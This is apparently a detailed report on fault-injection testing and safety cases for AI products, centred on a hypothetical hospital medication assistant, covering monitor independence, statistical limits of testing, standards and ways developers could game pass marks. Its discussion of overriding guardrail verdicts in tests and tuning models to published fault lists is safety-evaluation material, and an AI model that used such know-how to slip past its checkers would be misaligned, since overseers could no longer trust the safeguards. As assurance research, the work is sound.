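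The overlap can extend to the testing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes software projects in which one generative model writes the code, defends it and tests it, so a flaw the model cannot recognize goes undetected at all three stages. If the assistant's developer uses the same model to draft doses, write the fault list and score the runs, her coverage figure may be too high, and no margin of error would account for this.

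### Testing for overlap

The most direct test of whether two mechanisms miss faults independently is to give both the same faults and record which ones each catches. The second mechanism has to run even when the first has already raised a warning. Suppose the checker and a reviewing model each miss 50 of 1,000 wrong documents. If their misses were independent, about two or three documents would get past both. If 18 do, the joint miss rate is 1.8%, and the developer should use that figure in the risk calculation instead of 0.25%, the product of the two separate miss rates.

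The checker worked normally in all of those runs. The developer also needs to know what the reviewing model does when the checker is broken, particularly if the model's input includes the checker's verdict. A double injection tests this by swapping the document and also forcing the checker to report that the dose is fine. The tool in *When Agentic Executions Fail* can inject the second fault, because it can override the verdict of a guardrail, a component that blocks forbidden requests. If the reviewing model misses 5% of bad doses when it is given no verdict but 30% when it is given a false approval, it is relying on the checker, and the two aren't independent.

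Testers who combine faults should also run each fault alone, so they can tell what the combination adds. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) reports a car simulation in which a delayed engine-speed signal and a stuck accelerator-pedal sensor together moved the system from safe to faulty behaviour.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) offers a useful grid for planning tests, with the first fault in the rows, the second in the columns and single faults on the diagonal. The assistant's four classes, plus a lost warning and a wrong entry in the dose table, give six single faults and 30 ordered pairs. Fifty faults would give 2,450 pairs, too many to test thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues mention an existing method, lineage-driven fault injection, which picks the dependencies whose loss is most likely to spoil the result.

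Simulating a shared cause takes only one injection, provided the fault is injected before the paths divide. In the assistant, that means changing the pharmacy database and not just the sheet.

### How low a failure rate testing can show

The developer could skip the sum and measure wrong doses directly. If she asks n representative questions and gets no unflagged wrong dose, she can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. She needs about 30,000 questions to claim a rate below 100 per million, and about three million to claim a rate below one per million. At a minute per answer, pharmacists would need 50,000 hours to check three million answers.

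Fault injection produces listed faults faster than ordinary use does. It would take about 1.4 million ordinary questions for the campaign's 2,000 dangerous faults to occur on their own.

Measuring the reliability of the most critical systems by direct testing is infeasible. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs doesn't help much. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

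Butler and Finelli show that testing can't justify claiming the required failure rate for a redundant system by multiplying the modest rates of its components. Suppose separately written versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

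Butler and Finelli make one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. The medication assistant may qualify, although checking an answer takes far longer than producing it.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought that conclusion valid, but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. The dependability that testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle had become more important. For example, if the oracle recognises only 70% of the assistant's wrong doses, 30,000 apparently clean answers support an upper limit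 of about 143 wrong doses per million answers, not 100.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian inference can combine test results with what an assessor already has reason to believe. She starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. Evidence rarely justifies a complete distribution, so conservative Bayesian inference needs only the few probabilities she can defend. It then finds the prior that fits them and gives the least favourable answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls this the "worst case" prior.

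Suppose an improved version of the assistant comes with evidence that its rate of unflagged wrong doses is at most ε = 10 per million, and the assessor holds this with probability θ. She wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most b = 100 per million. The worst prior puts all of θ at exactly 10 per million and the rest just above 100, where a clean record is as likely as it can be for a system that breaks the claim. After k questions without a wrong dose, her confidence is at least

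θ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [θ(1 − ε)ᵏ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ᵏ]

| Prior confidence in 10 per million or better | Clean questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 70% | about 23,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

With weak prior evidence, the method requires slightly more than the 30,000 questions of the ordinary test. Strong prior evidence removes the need for most of those questions. But an assessor who started with θ at 95% would need no test, so the argument can be no stronger than the reasons for choosing θ.

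Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free runs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. If she specifies only three probabilities from that prior, she needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 runs, depending on where she draws the boundaries.

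In the assistant's example, a single failure would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, since "at most 10 per million" includes a rate of exactly zero. The worst prior would now put all of θ at zero, and a system that never fails cannot have produced the failure. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad require evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. In their example, one failure raises the total to between about 52,000 and 63,000 runs. They also cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright on what to do after a repair. Keeping the old runs, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than starting a new count.

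The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case in which prior evidence is weak and failures may come in clusters. Additional clean runs can then eventually lower the assessor's justified confidence, because a system slightly worse than claimed could also have many clean runs between clusters.

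Injection results can contribute to θ, together with fault rates and analysis of the checker's code. The developer can't also count the same runs in the clean record. A high θ also needs a credible limit on unlisted faults. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) observed that formalizing such arguments usually makes the claim more modest and shows which evidence is still missing. For the assistant, the missing evidence is mostly the fault rates.

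### Getting the rates from the field

A supervised trial can supply the first fault rates, and monitoring in normal use can refine them. Some faults are easy to count because the software can log every timeout and compare the date of each patient record with the latest one on file. The developer then multiplies each rate by the share of those faults that would have led to a wrong dose, which matched test runs can estimate. Wrong documents take more work because a pharmacist has to compare each sheet with its request. If she finds 40 dangerous mismatches in 100,000 questions, the 95% interval is about 290 to 540 per million. For corrupted output, two cases in 100,000 questions would give an interval of 2 to 72 per million. That range is very wide, but with 98% coverage, even 72 faults per million questions would add only about 1.4 wrong doses.

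Counting warnings takes less work but is riskier. Suppose the assistant catches 376 wrong documents per million questions. At the measured coverage of 94%, that means there were 400 wrong documents and it missed 24. But if coverage on the wards is really 80%, there were 470 and it missed 94. The developer therefore needs to check some answers that carried no warning. She would expect to find less than one wrong dose in a random sample of 10,000 such answers, so she should check more of the questions where mistakes are likely, such as those about drugs with similar names, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

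Comparing what two mechanisms catch in the field can also give a misleading estimate of what both miss. Suppose the log shows 361 wrong documents that both caught, 19 that only the checker caught and 19 that only the reviewing model caught. If misses are independent, about one more got past both (19 × 19 / 361). Now suppose both miss the same 20 of 400 wrong documents. The log shows 380 joint catches and no disagreement, so the same calculation estimates that none got past both, when 20 did.

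Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They present both models with a claim and its opposite, such as that a dose is within the permitted range and that the dose is outside that range. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their tests, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't expose an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

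Field rates also go out of date. Kläs and colleagues treat the share of inputs outside the intended scope as growing over time, and estimate it from records of where vehicles have been and how often traffic signs change. The hospital could similarly log new drugs, new wards and changes to the document store, and count wrong documents again after each major change.

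## Whether AI products could have pass marks for fault injection

A hospital given an estimate of 87.4 wrong doses per million questions still has to decide whether that is too many. Car engineers have set limits for such decisions, such as a single-point fault metric of at least 99% at ASIL D. An AI developer could easily copy the 99% limit, but it would mean much less without the conditions behind it.

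### What gives the automotive thresholds their meaning

Chip engineers agree on a fault model, mostly stuck and flipped bits, so two laboratories testing the same part would inject much the same faults. They can use failure rates from handbooks and field returns to convert a coverage figure into a probability of harm. They define a safe state, such as switching off the motor, so testers know which response to look for. The design is stable, so the part they tested is the same as the one in the car. They also have a history of comparable products that people trust, and ISO 26262 treats its targets as a comparison with those products.

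| Condition | AI accelerator | Battery charge estimator | Medication assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed fault model | Yes, stuck and flipped bits | For sensor faults, but not for gaps in training data | Only for simple faults such as timeouts |
| Usable failure rates | Yes | For the sensors, but not for the model's own mistakes | Only from its own trial |
| Defined safe state | Repeat the calculation or switch to a backup | Block the estimate | Unclear, because withholding a dose can also do harm |
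| Stable design | Yes | Until the next retraining | No |
| Trusted comparable products | Yes, other protected chips | Conventional estimators | None |

An accelerator can meet all five conditions if the claim covers only random hardware failures. ISO 26262 covers an accelerator in a car as it does any other hardware, so the existing targets apply without a new rule for AI. Passing would give no evidence about the neural network on the chip, because a network can misread an image even on hardware with no faults.

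The battery estimator is a harder case. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then release gas into the cabin. The estimate behaves like a sensor reading, so the researchers took its failure modes from the sensor list in Part 5 of ISO 26262. They forced single bits of the inputs to 0 or 1 and compared the resulting estimates with those from undamaged data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors.

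The study set no pass mark, and its design shows how easily a pass mark could mislead. The researchers injected 372 faults, covering 62 bits of each input. About three-quarters of these faults change the reading by less than 1% because of how computers store numbers, so nearly any estimator would pass a mark of "harmless in 70% of injections". The researchers also measured the size of each error but not its direction, although they link the most severe hazard to estimates that are too low.

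They propose a simple monitor that uses no machine learning to block dangerous estimates, but leave testing it to future work. A pass mark would suit this monitor better than it would suit the network. Testers would have to inject the voltage fault before the signal reaches the monitor or the network, because a monitor that reads the same false voltage as the network may fail to block the bad estimate.

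The medication assistant meets none of the conditions fully. Another developer would draw up a different fault list. Withholding a dose protects the patient from a wrong one, but the delay can be dangerous if the drug is urgent. The design also keeps changing. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what testers examined. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that retraining even on the same data can produce a different network, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an old safety assessment.

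In the automotive standard ISO 26262, diagnostic coverage is a share of a hardware failure rate. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the term to AI, claiming that a runtime monitor can provide the "necessary diagnostic coverage" under the standard when an AI component fails silently. Before that coverage can have a pass mark, somebody has to establish which AI failures count, how often they occur and how much coverage is necessary.

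### A rule for hardware and a rule for software

The problem predates today's language models. In 2017, Salay and colleagues checked the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 listed for individual software units. About 40% did not apply to machine learning at all, mostly because they assume a programmer wrote the code line by line. Fault injection did apply, since testers can break connections in a neural network or change its weights at random.

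Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then reviewed every software requirement in Part 6 and found a more basic obstacle. The standard assumes a complete specification, which nobody can write for recognising a pedestrian. Without one, only about half of the recommended verification and testing methods remain usable, even if engineers can interpret the model. Testers can still inject faults into the network, but they have no complete rule for judging its outputs.

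Salay and Czarnecki also describe a conflict over error rates. A very low failure rate is acceptable for hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures, but every software failure on a known input is serious because programmers can remove its cause. Neither rule fits trained models well, because their failures are systematic, yet they usually get some test cases wrong, and a developer can't always fix one case without disturbing others. A pass mark for an AI product could therefore allow a small share of misses, as for hardware, or none on known cases, as for software.

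Two of their proposals help to decide which rule applies where. The first would allow machine learning only for requirements that nobody can specify completely. For example, a programmed component can detect any obstacle within ten metres, but distinguishing pedestrians from other obstacles requires a trained one. The second is that developers should write the strongest partial specification they can for the trained component, such as that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall.

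The medication assistant's dose table is a partial specification of this kind, because it rules out some wrong doses but not all of them. Testers can demand that the checker catch every dose outside the range, because the rule for those is complete. For wrong doses inside the range, they will have to accept some rate of misses.

### What standards and the law ask for

Five texts are relevant. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in cars. TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions generally, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a follow-up to it. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.

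| Text | Status | Does it ask for fault injection? | Does it set a number? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Its headings don't name it, but an annex adapts the parts of ISO 26262 that recommend it | No general one; it gives guidance on designing thresholds |
| TR 5469 | Published in January 2024, for information only | No requirement, though it covers fault models and random hardware failures | No; it discusses how to derive acceptance criteria |
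| TS 22440 | In preparation | Its stated scope covers methods and techniques without naming any | None in its stated scope |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020 | It requires safety cases to address testing; UL's summary doesn't name fault injection | Not for the product |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with postponed duties | It requires resilience to faults but names no test | No; developers declare their own accuracy levels |

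ISO explains in the introduction to PAS 8800 why it sets no general limit. Uses of AI vary so widely, and the technology changes so fast, that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. Each developer has to argue instead that the risk in its own project is low enough.

PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into allowable error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that nobody has done so for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and can hand control back to the driver. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for language models in cars around the hazard of delayed steering, and finds the solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. Neither standard covers the medication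 assistant, but its developer also has to work out what an acceptable risk to patients means for each component.

TR 5469 observes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The report is informative, so it sets no requirements that a product could fail. TS 22440 will probably be stricter. The German standards body DIN lists the first part of TS 22440 under the title "Requirements" and says developers should use it with existing functional safety standards. BSI describes a second part with guidance. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's (ISS) project page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

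ISO 26262 may also change. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and appear in 2027. The edition was still a working draft in March 2026, so that date now looks too early.

UL 4600 standardises the safety argument. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, an engineer at Edge Case Research, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL, its publisher, says the standard prescribes topics a safety case has to address. The scope section, as published by ANSI, the American standards institute, calls the requirements necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

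The AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to withstand faults. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A regulator could accept a fault-injection campaign as evidence of resilience, but the article does not set a required coverage.

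Harmonised standards are supposed to give these words a technical meaning, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the legal provisions and offer their analysis to help with the drafting.

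The standards bodies have more time than they expected. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which would probably include the medication assistant.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests recording how often an AI agent takes an unsafe action, whether it asks for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. The paper offers these measures as evidence for a functional safety analysis, not as a standard, so a developer who used them would still have to choose the pass marks.

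### Five possible pass marks

Until a standard supplies limits, a hospital or an assessor could set its own. The thresholds below are invented.

| Criterion | Example threshold for the medication assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Injections trigger every declared safety mechanism | The checker warns about doses above the range, doses below it and drugs missing from its table, and every warning reaches the display |
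| No miss on a fixed list of severe faults | 60 faults that could kill or seriously injure a patient, ten runs each, no wrong dose without a warning |
| A lower bound on coverage in each fault class | At least 90% in every class, at 95% confidence |
| No decline from the previous version | No class more than one percentage point worse, at 95% confidence |
| A limit on estimated residual risk | At most 100 wrong doses without a warning per million questions |

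All five also need a limit on false alarms, for example 2% of fault-free runs.

**Triggering every mechanism** is the easiest criterion to apply, because nobody has to know how often faults occur. The developer lists the mechanisms and the specified response of each, and provides logs showing that injected faults produced those responses in the version on sale. The test would expose a checker that a programmer switched off during development and forgot to switch on again. Salay and Czarnecki would also have testers establish why each test passed. If a warning came from the model rather than the checker, the checker is still untested.

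A developer could pass by declaring fewer mechanisms, or by injecting only doses a thousand times the maximum. An assessor can prevent the first by taking the list of mechanisms from the safety argument, so that every mechanism the argument relies on is tested. Injecting doses just outside the permitted range prevents the second.

A pass mark could require that the assistant miss no severe faults. Pharmacists would have to agree on the list of severe faults before the test, and testers would have to repeat each fault because the model's drafts vary. If the assistant misses one of the faults 5% of the time, ten repeats of that fault will show no misses in about 60% of campaigns. Testers would need 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

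The criterion also becomes stricter as the list grows. A product that misses the fault in one run in 1,000 would pass a test of 60 runs 94% of the time, but a test of 600 runs only 55% of the time. Developers therefore have a reason to argue for a short list. They could also write a special rule for each of the 60 faults and leave the assistant just as likely to miss faults that aren't on the list. Outside testers can make this harder by keeping some variants secret and replacing them once they become known.

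**A lower bound for each class.** The assistant's latest campaign had 500 runs per class. The exact bounds below assume that every run used a different question.

| Fault class | Measured coverage | Lower bound at 95% confidence | At least 90%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong document | 94.0% | 91.9% | Yes |
| Stale patient record | 86.0% | 83.2% | No |
| Tool timeout | 99.8% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Corrupted output | 98.0% | 96.6% | Yes |

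The assistant fails because of stale records, but the developer could make it pass without changing the product by merging stale records and timeouts into a single class called "data problems". That class would have a coverage of 92.9%, with a lower bound of 91.4%. She could also fill a class with easy faults, or repeat the campaign until the assistant passes. A class with a true coverage of exactly 90% passes only about one campaign in 25, but it has a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten campaigns. The assessor should therefore fix the classes, the source of the faults and the number of campaigns in advance.

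Good products can also fail this criterion. With 500 runs, a class passes if the assistant misses at most 38. A product with a true coverage of 92% would pass only about four times in ten, so a developer whose product is close to the limit needs a much larger campaign.

**No decline.** Testers give both versions the same faults and questions and count the cases where only one of them fails. Suppose the new version catches 15 wrong documents that the old one missed, and misses 15 that the old one caught. Measured coverage is unchanged, but with 500 pairs of runs, the true coverage could be up to 1.8 points lower, so the new version fails the one-point limit. At the same rate of disagreement, about 1,600 pairs would be enough to pass. A pharmacist should also look at the 15 new misses, since they may be more dangerous than the old ones.

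Ten updates that each lower coverage by 0.8 points could all pass in large enough tests and together lower it by eight points, so testers should also compare each version with a fixed reference. Even if coverage stays the same, the product can become more dangerous, for example because a new retriever fetches more wrong documents. Comparing versions partly substitutes for the history of trusted products that car engineers have, but nobody has shown that the assistant's first version was safe.

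**A limit on residual risk** is the criterion closest to what a hospital wants to know, but it needs the most evidence: fault rates from the wards, coverage for each class of fault and an allowance for unlisted faults. The estimate of 87.4 wrong doses per million is below the limit of 100, even with the sampling error of the injections included. But if wrong documents are twice as common as the developer thinks, the estimate rises to 111.4 and the assistant fails.

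The easiest way to pass is to change an assumption. Lowering the assumed rate of unlisted faults from 50 to 10 per million would cut the estimate to 47.4. Counting simple questions that need no dose would also lower the estimate, because it would increase the number of questions without adding wrong doses. An assessor should ask for the result under several assumptions and reject a product that passes only under the most favourable one.

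The limit also needs a reason. Kläs and colleagues suggest taking it from an existing safety standard or requiring a positive risk balance, meaning the product must reduce risk overall. To use a positive risk balance, the hospital would need to know how many wrong doses go unnoticed on the same wards without the assistant.

### The dispute over numerical targets

Kläs and colleagues make the most detailed case for numerical targets. They accept that software fails systematically, but they expect some faults to remain in any trained component and note that testers can estimate how often real inputs will activate those faults. A target also requires developers to account for weaknesses they might overlook in a written argument. In the paper's stop-sign example, mistakes in 0.1% of the test labels could use up two-thirds of the failures allowed within the intended area of use, which a developer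 might never notice if they only wrote that staff had labelled the images carefully.

Numbers also help buyers and assessors. A hospital can compare two assistants if both developers used the same faults, workload and confidence level. An assessor can refuse a product that misses the limit without first winning an argument with its developer. Adler and Klaes prefer assurance cases to fixed tables of safety measures, but they found in discussions with industry, insurers and standards bodies that there are no objective criteria for accepting an assurance case, so two auditors may reach different verdicts.

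The same two researchers argue against extending the integrity levels of existing standards to AI. At SIL 4, the strictest level in IEC 61508, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks are wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times.

This gap is a better argument against relying on the model alone than against having a target. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 answers and a checker catches 95% of its mistakes, a wrong answer gets through once in 20,000, which is within the SIL 4 range. However, the checker has to catch 95% of the model's real mistakes, and injected ones may be easier to catch.

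False precision is a more serious objection. In Cha and colleagues' chip campaign, reclassifying faults changed the result by far more than the stated margin of error, and an AI product's fault classes are even less settled. A number stated with its assumptions is easier to challenge than a word like "robust", as supporters of targets can reply, but it is hard to keep the assumptions with the number once it appears in a sales brochure or a contract. Putting a number on the assessor's confidence in the whole argument would not help either. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on such techniques when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

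Critics can also object that developers will tune their products to the list. Reviewers already have to check hardware engineers' metrics for padding, and an AI developer can go further by training the model on the listed faults. Testers can measure this tuning by also using secret faults. If the assistant handles 99% of the published faults and 85% of equally difficult secret ones, the 14-point difference is a rough estimate of how much tuning raised the published score. But developers learn little from failures they aren't allowed to see, and other laboratories can't repeat the test.

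These objections weaken a pass more than a failure. An assistant that misses 70 of 500 realistic stale records has a problem even if the fault list is incomplete, but one that passes may only have been tested on the wrong faults. Kläs and colleagues therefore pair the numerical target with a separate duty to reduce failures as far as reasonably practicable, even after the product meets the target. A hospital could do the same by rejecting any version that scores below 90% in any class, and requiring the developer of a version that passes to explain each remaining miss and why she hasn't fixed it.

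## Stating and checking claims in a safety case

A fault-injection result can support a modest claim almost on its own, but stronger claims need a lot of other evidence. The table ranks six claims that a developer might base on a fault-injection campaign, from least to most demanding.

| Claim | What the developer needs besides the injection result |
| --- | --- |
| A specific flaw exists | A log that lets others reproduce it, and a fault-free run for comparison |
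| A mechanism responded as specified to these faults | The specification, and a record of which component responded |
| Coverage is at least a stated value for a stated population of faults | A representative sample of that population, a tested oracle and a confidence bound |
| One version handles these faults better than another | The same campaign on both versions, with repeated fault-free runs |
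| Residual risk is below a limit | Fault rates from real use, an allowance for unlisted faults and a basis for the limit |
| No dangerous fault remains | A complete list of everything that could go wrong |

### What the six claims require

One reproducible run is enough to show a flaw. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that change airline bookings. The injected fault blocked a change, but the booking tool still reported success. An agent built on the model deepseek-v4-pro relied on the false report in all 30 runs, which is a flaw even if real booking systems rarely send false confirmations.

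The five agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%). Whether they ignored contrary evidence can be tested only in runs where they saw some, which here meant reading the booking again. In 57 runs the agent had reread the booking in time, and in 17 of those (30%) it still relied on the report. In the 84 runs where the agent had not reread it in time, it always relied on the report. A claim that the agents ignored contrary evidence therefore rests on 57 runs, none of them with deepseek-v4-pro. He and colleagues recommend reporting each claim with the number of runs that can support it.

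A mechanism can also respond as specified and still miss faults, as the pedal sensor's range check did. Suppose again that the model noticed 50 of the 500 wrong documents and the medication assistant's checker caught the wrong dose in 420 of the other 450 cases. If the 30 doses it missed were all within the permitted range, the checker met its specification in all 450 cases but caught only 93% of the wrong doses.

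A coverage claim also needs a defined population, such as the wrong sheets the retriever fetches on the adult wards. The testers then have to sample from that population and correct for repeated questions and scoring errors.

A comparison between versions doesn't need a population if it covers only a fixed list of faults, but it does need a second campaign and a way to rule out chance. In *AgentCheck*, an agent using DeepSeek passed 105 of 120 tests, one using Gemini passed 96 and one using Llama passed 77. Chance can't plausibly explain DeepSeek's lead over Llama, but it would produce a gap of at least nine tests between equally good agents about one time in nine. DeepSeek's lead over Gemini came entirely from tests with bad data, where DeepSeek passed 29 of 40 and Gemini passed 19. On the other 80 tests, Gemini passed 77 and DeepSeek passed 76, so which agent is better for a product depends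 on the faults the product will encounter.

The result of a comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compares models that reason at length with sibling models that do not. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. They recovered about equally often. The study also shows why testers need to repeat fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. When the fault was a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, agreement with a fault-free run was about 60%, so those faults had little or no measurable effect on the final state. Only a missing tool had a clear effect, reducing agreement to 39.9%. A tester who assumed that fault-free runs always agree would have concluded that all four faults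 changed the final state.

A claim about residual risk also needs fault rates and an allowance for unlisted faults, which no injection can supply.

Fault injection cannot establish that no dangerous fault remains. A campaign that finds nothing looks the same whether the product has no faults or the testers didn't think of the right ones. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes the setting of many AI systems as an open context, meaning an environment that nobody can specify completely. It contains conditions that nobody foresaw, and it changes after the design is finished, as a hospital does when it adds drugs, wards and staff.

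A narrower version can be realistic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a framework for more rigorous safety cases, allow a claim that a system has no faults if the developer also estimates how likely the claim is to be true. The checker compares a dose with two limits in a few lines of ordinary code, and a mathematical proof could show that this code warns about every dose outside those limits. The proof would not show that the limits are right or that the warning reaches the display.

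### An argument for the medication assistant

A short argument for one narrow claim might look like this, with invented details as before.

**Claim.** In at least 90% of cases where version 3.2 on the adult wards receives a wrong information sheet that would lead to a wrong dose, it warns the nurse, withholds the dose or shows the right dose.

**Evidence.** It did so in 470 of 500 injections, each on a different question. The lower bound is 91.9% at 95% confidence.

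| Assumption | Support | Open doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The swapped sheets resemble the retriever's real mistakes | Testers used mistakes that pharmacists had found in 5,000 past requests | The hospital has since added 40 drugs |
| The questions resemble those on the wards | Testers drew them at random from last quarter's requests | The sample has few requests from night shifts |
| The oracle recognised every wrong dose | Two pharmacists scored each run separately and discussed disagreements | Neither saw the patient's full history |
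| The hospital runs the version that the testers had | The version numbers of the model, prompt, tools and dose table match | The model's provider might change it without notice |

The developer must also argue that these four assumptions are the only ones that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby make this a separate claim with its own evidence, because a missing assumption is easy to overlook when each listed one has good support.

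The provider's model is a particular difficulty. Adler and Klaes propose modular safety cases, in which a supplier guarantees certain properties and the buyer builds on those guarantees. But developers of the most advanced models don't currently offer safety cases that customers could use in this way, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The assistant's developer therefore has to rely mostly on her own tests.

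If an assessor is 95% sure of the injection result and of each of the four assumptions, and her doubts are independent, she can be only 77% sure of the whole argument (0.95⁵). To be 95% sure of the whole, she must be about 99% sure of each part. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this calculation for a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks and found that each part needed 99.3% confidence.

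Given the doubts about numerical confidence scores, such calculations are better for finding the weakest part of an argument than for stating overall confidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) summarises Bloomfield and Rushby's later view that no single measurement captures confidence. For the assistant, the assessor could simply identify the open doubt most likely to bring coverage below 90% and investigate it first.

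### Rewriting three overclaims

An accurate claim names the faults, the workload, the version, the oracle and the confidence. Sales material and summaries tend to drop all five.

**"The checker catches 94% of errors."** A supportable version would be:

> In 500 runs of version 3.2, testers replaced the correct information sheet with one that the retriever had wrongly fetched before. Each run used a different question from the adult wards, and the wrong sheet would have led to a wrong dose unless something intervened. Pharmacists judged that the assistant handled the fault in 470 runs (94.0%, and at least 91.9% at 95% confidence). The checker caught the wrong dose in 420 of those runs.

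The original claim attributed the model's work to the checker and extended a result about wrong documents to all errors. The same assistant handled only 86% of stale patient records.

**"The assistant copes with 99.8% of laboratory outages."** The campaign supports this:

> Testers ran version 3.2 of the assistant on 500 different adult-ward questions that needed a kidney result. In each run, the laboratory service returned a timeout message once and worked normally on the next call. Pharmacists judged that the assistant handled the fault in 499 runs (99.8%, and at least 99.1% at 95% confidence). Testers did not try longer outages or a service that returns nothing.

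How long a fault lasts can decide the result, because an agent that retries will recover from any fault that occurs only once. The faults in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* occurred only once. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test system that also controls whether the fault persists in later calls.

**"Fault injection proves that fewer than 100 answers in a million contain an unflagged wrong dose."** The honest version is an estimate:

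> For version 3.2 on the adult wards, the developer estimates 87.4 unflagged wrong doses per million questions. The four tested fault classes account for 37.4 of these, with a 95% margin of ±9.4 for sampling error in the injections. The developer assumes that untested faults account for the other 50. Pharmacists scored the injections, and the fault rates come from a supervised trial of 100,000 questions. If wrong documents are twice as common as in the trial, the total rises to 111.4.

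From this, the hospital can see which part of the estimate to question. A precise statement can also be short. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* gives its fault model, tasks and numbers of clean and faulted runs in a few lines.

Even a simply worded claim can hide failures. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually "pass N tests" if nobody counts the failures. They would instead write that the system passed N tests in succession and that no other test failed.

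### Looking for defeaters

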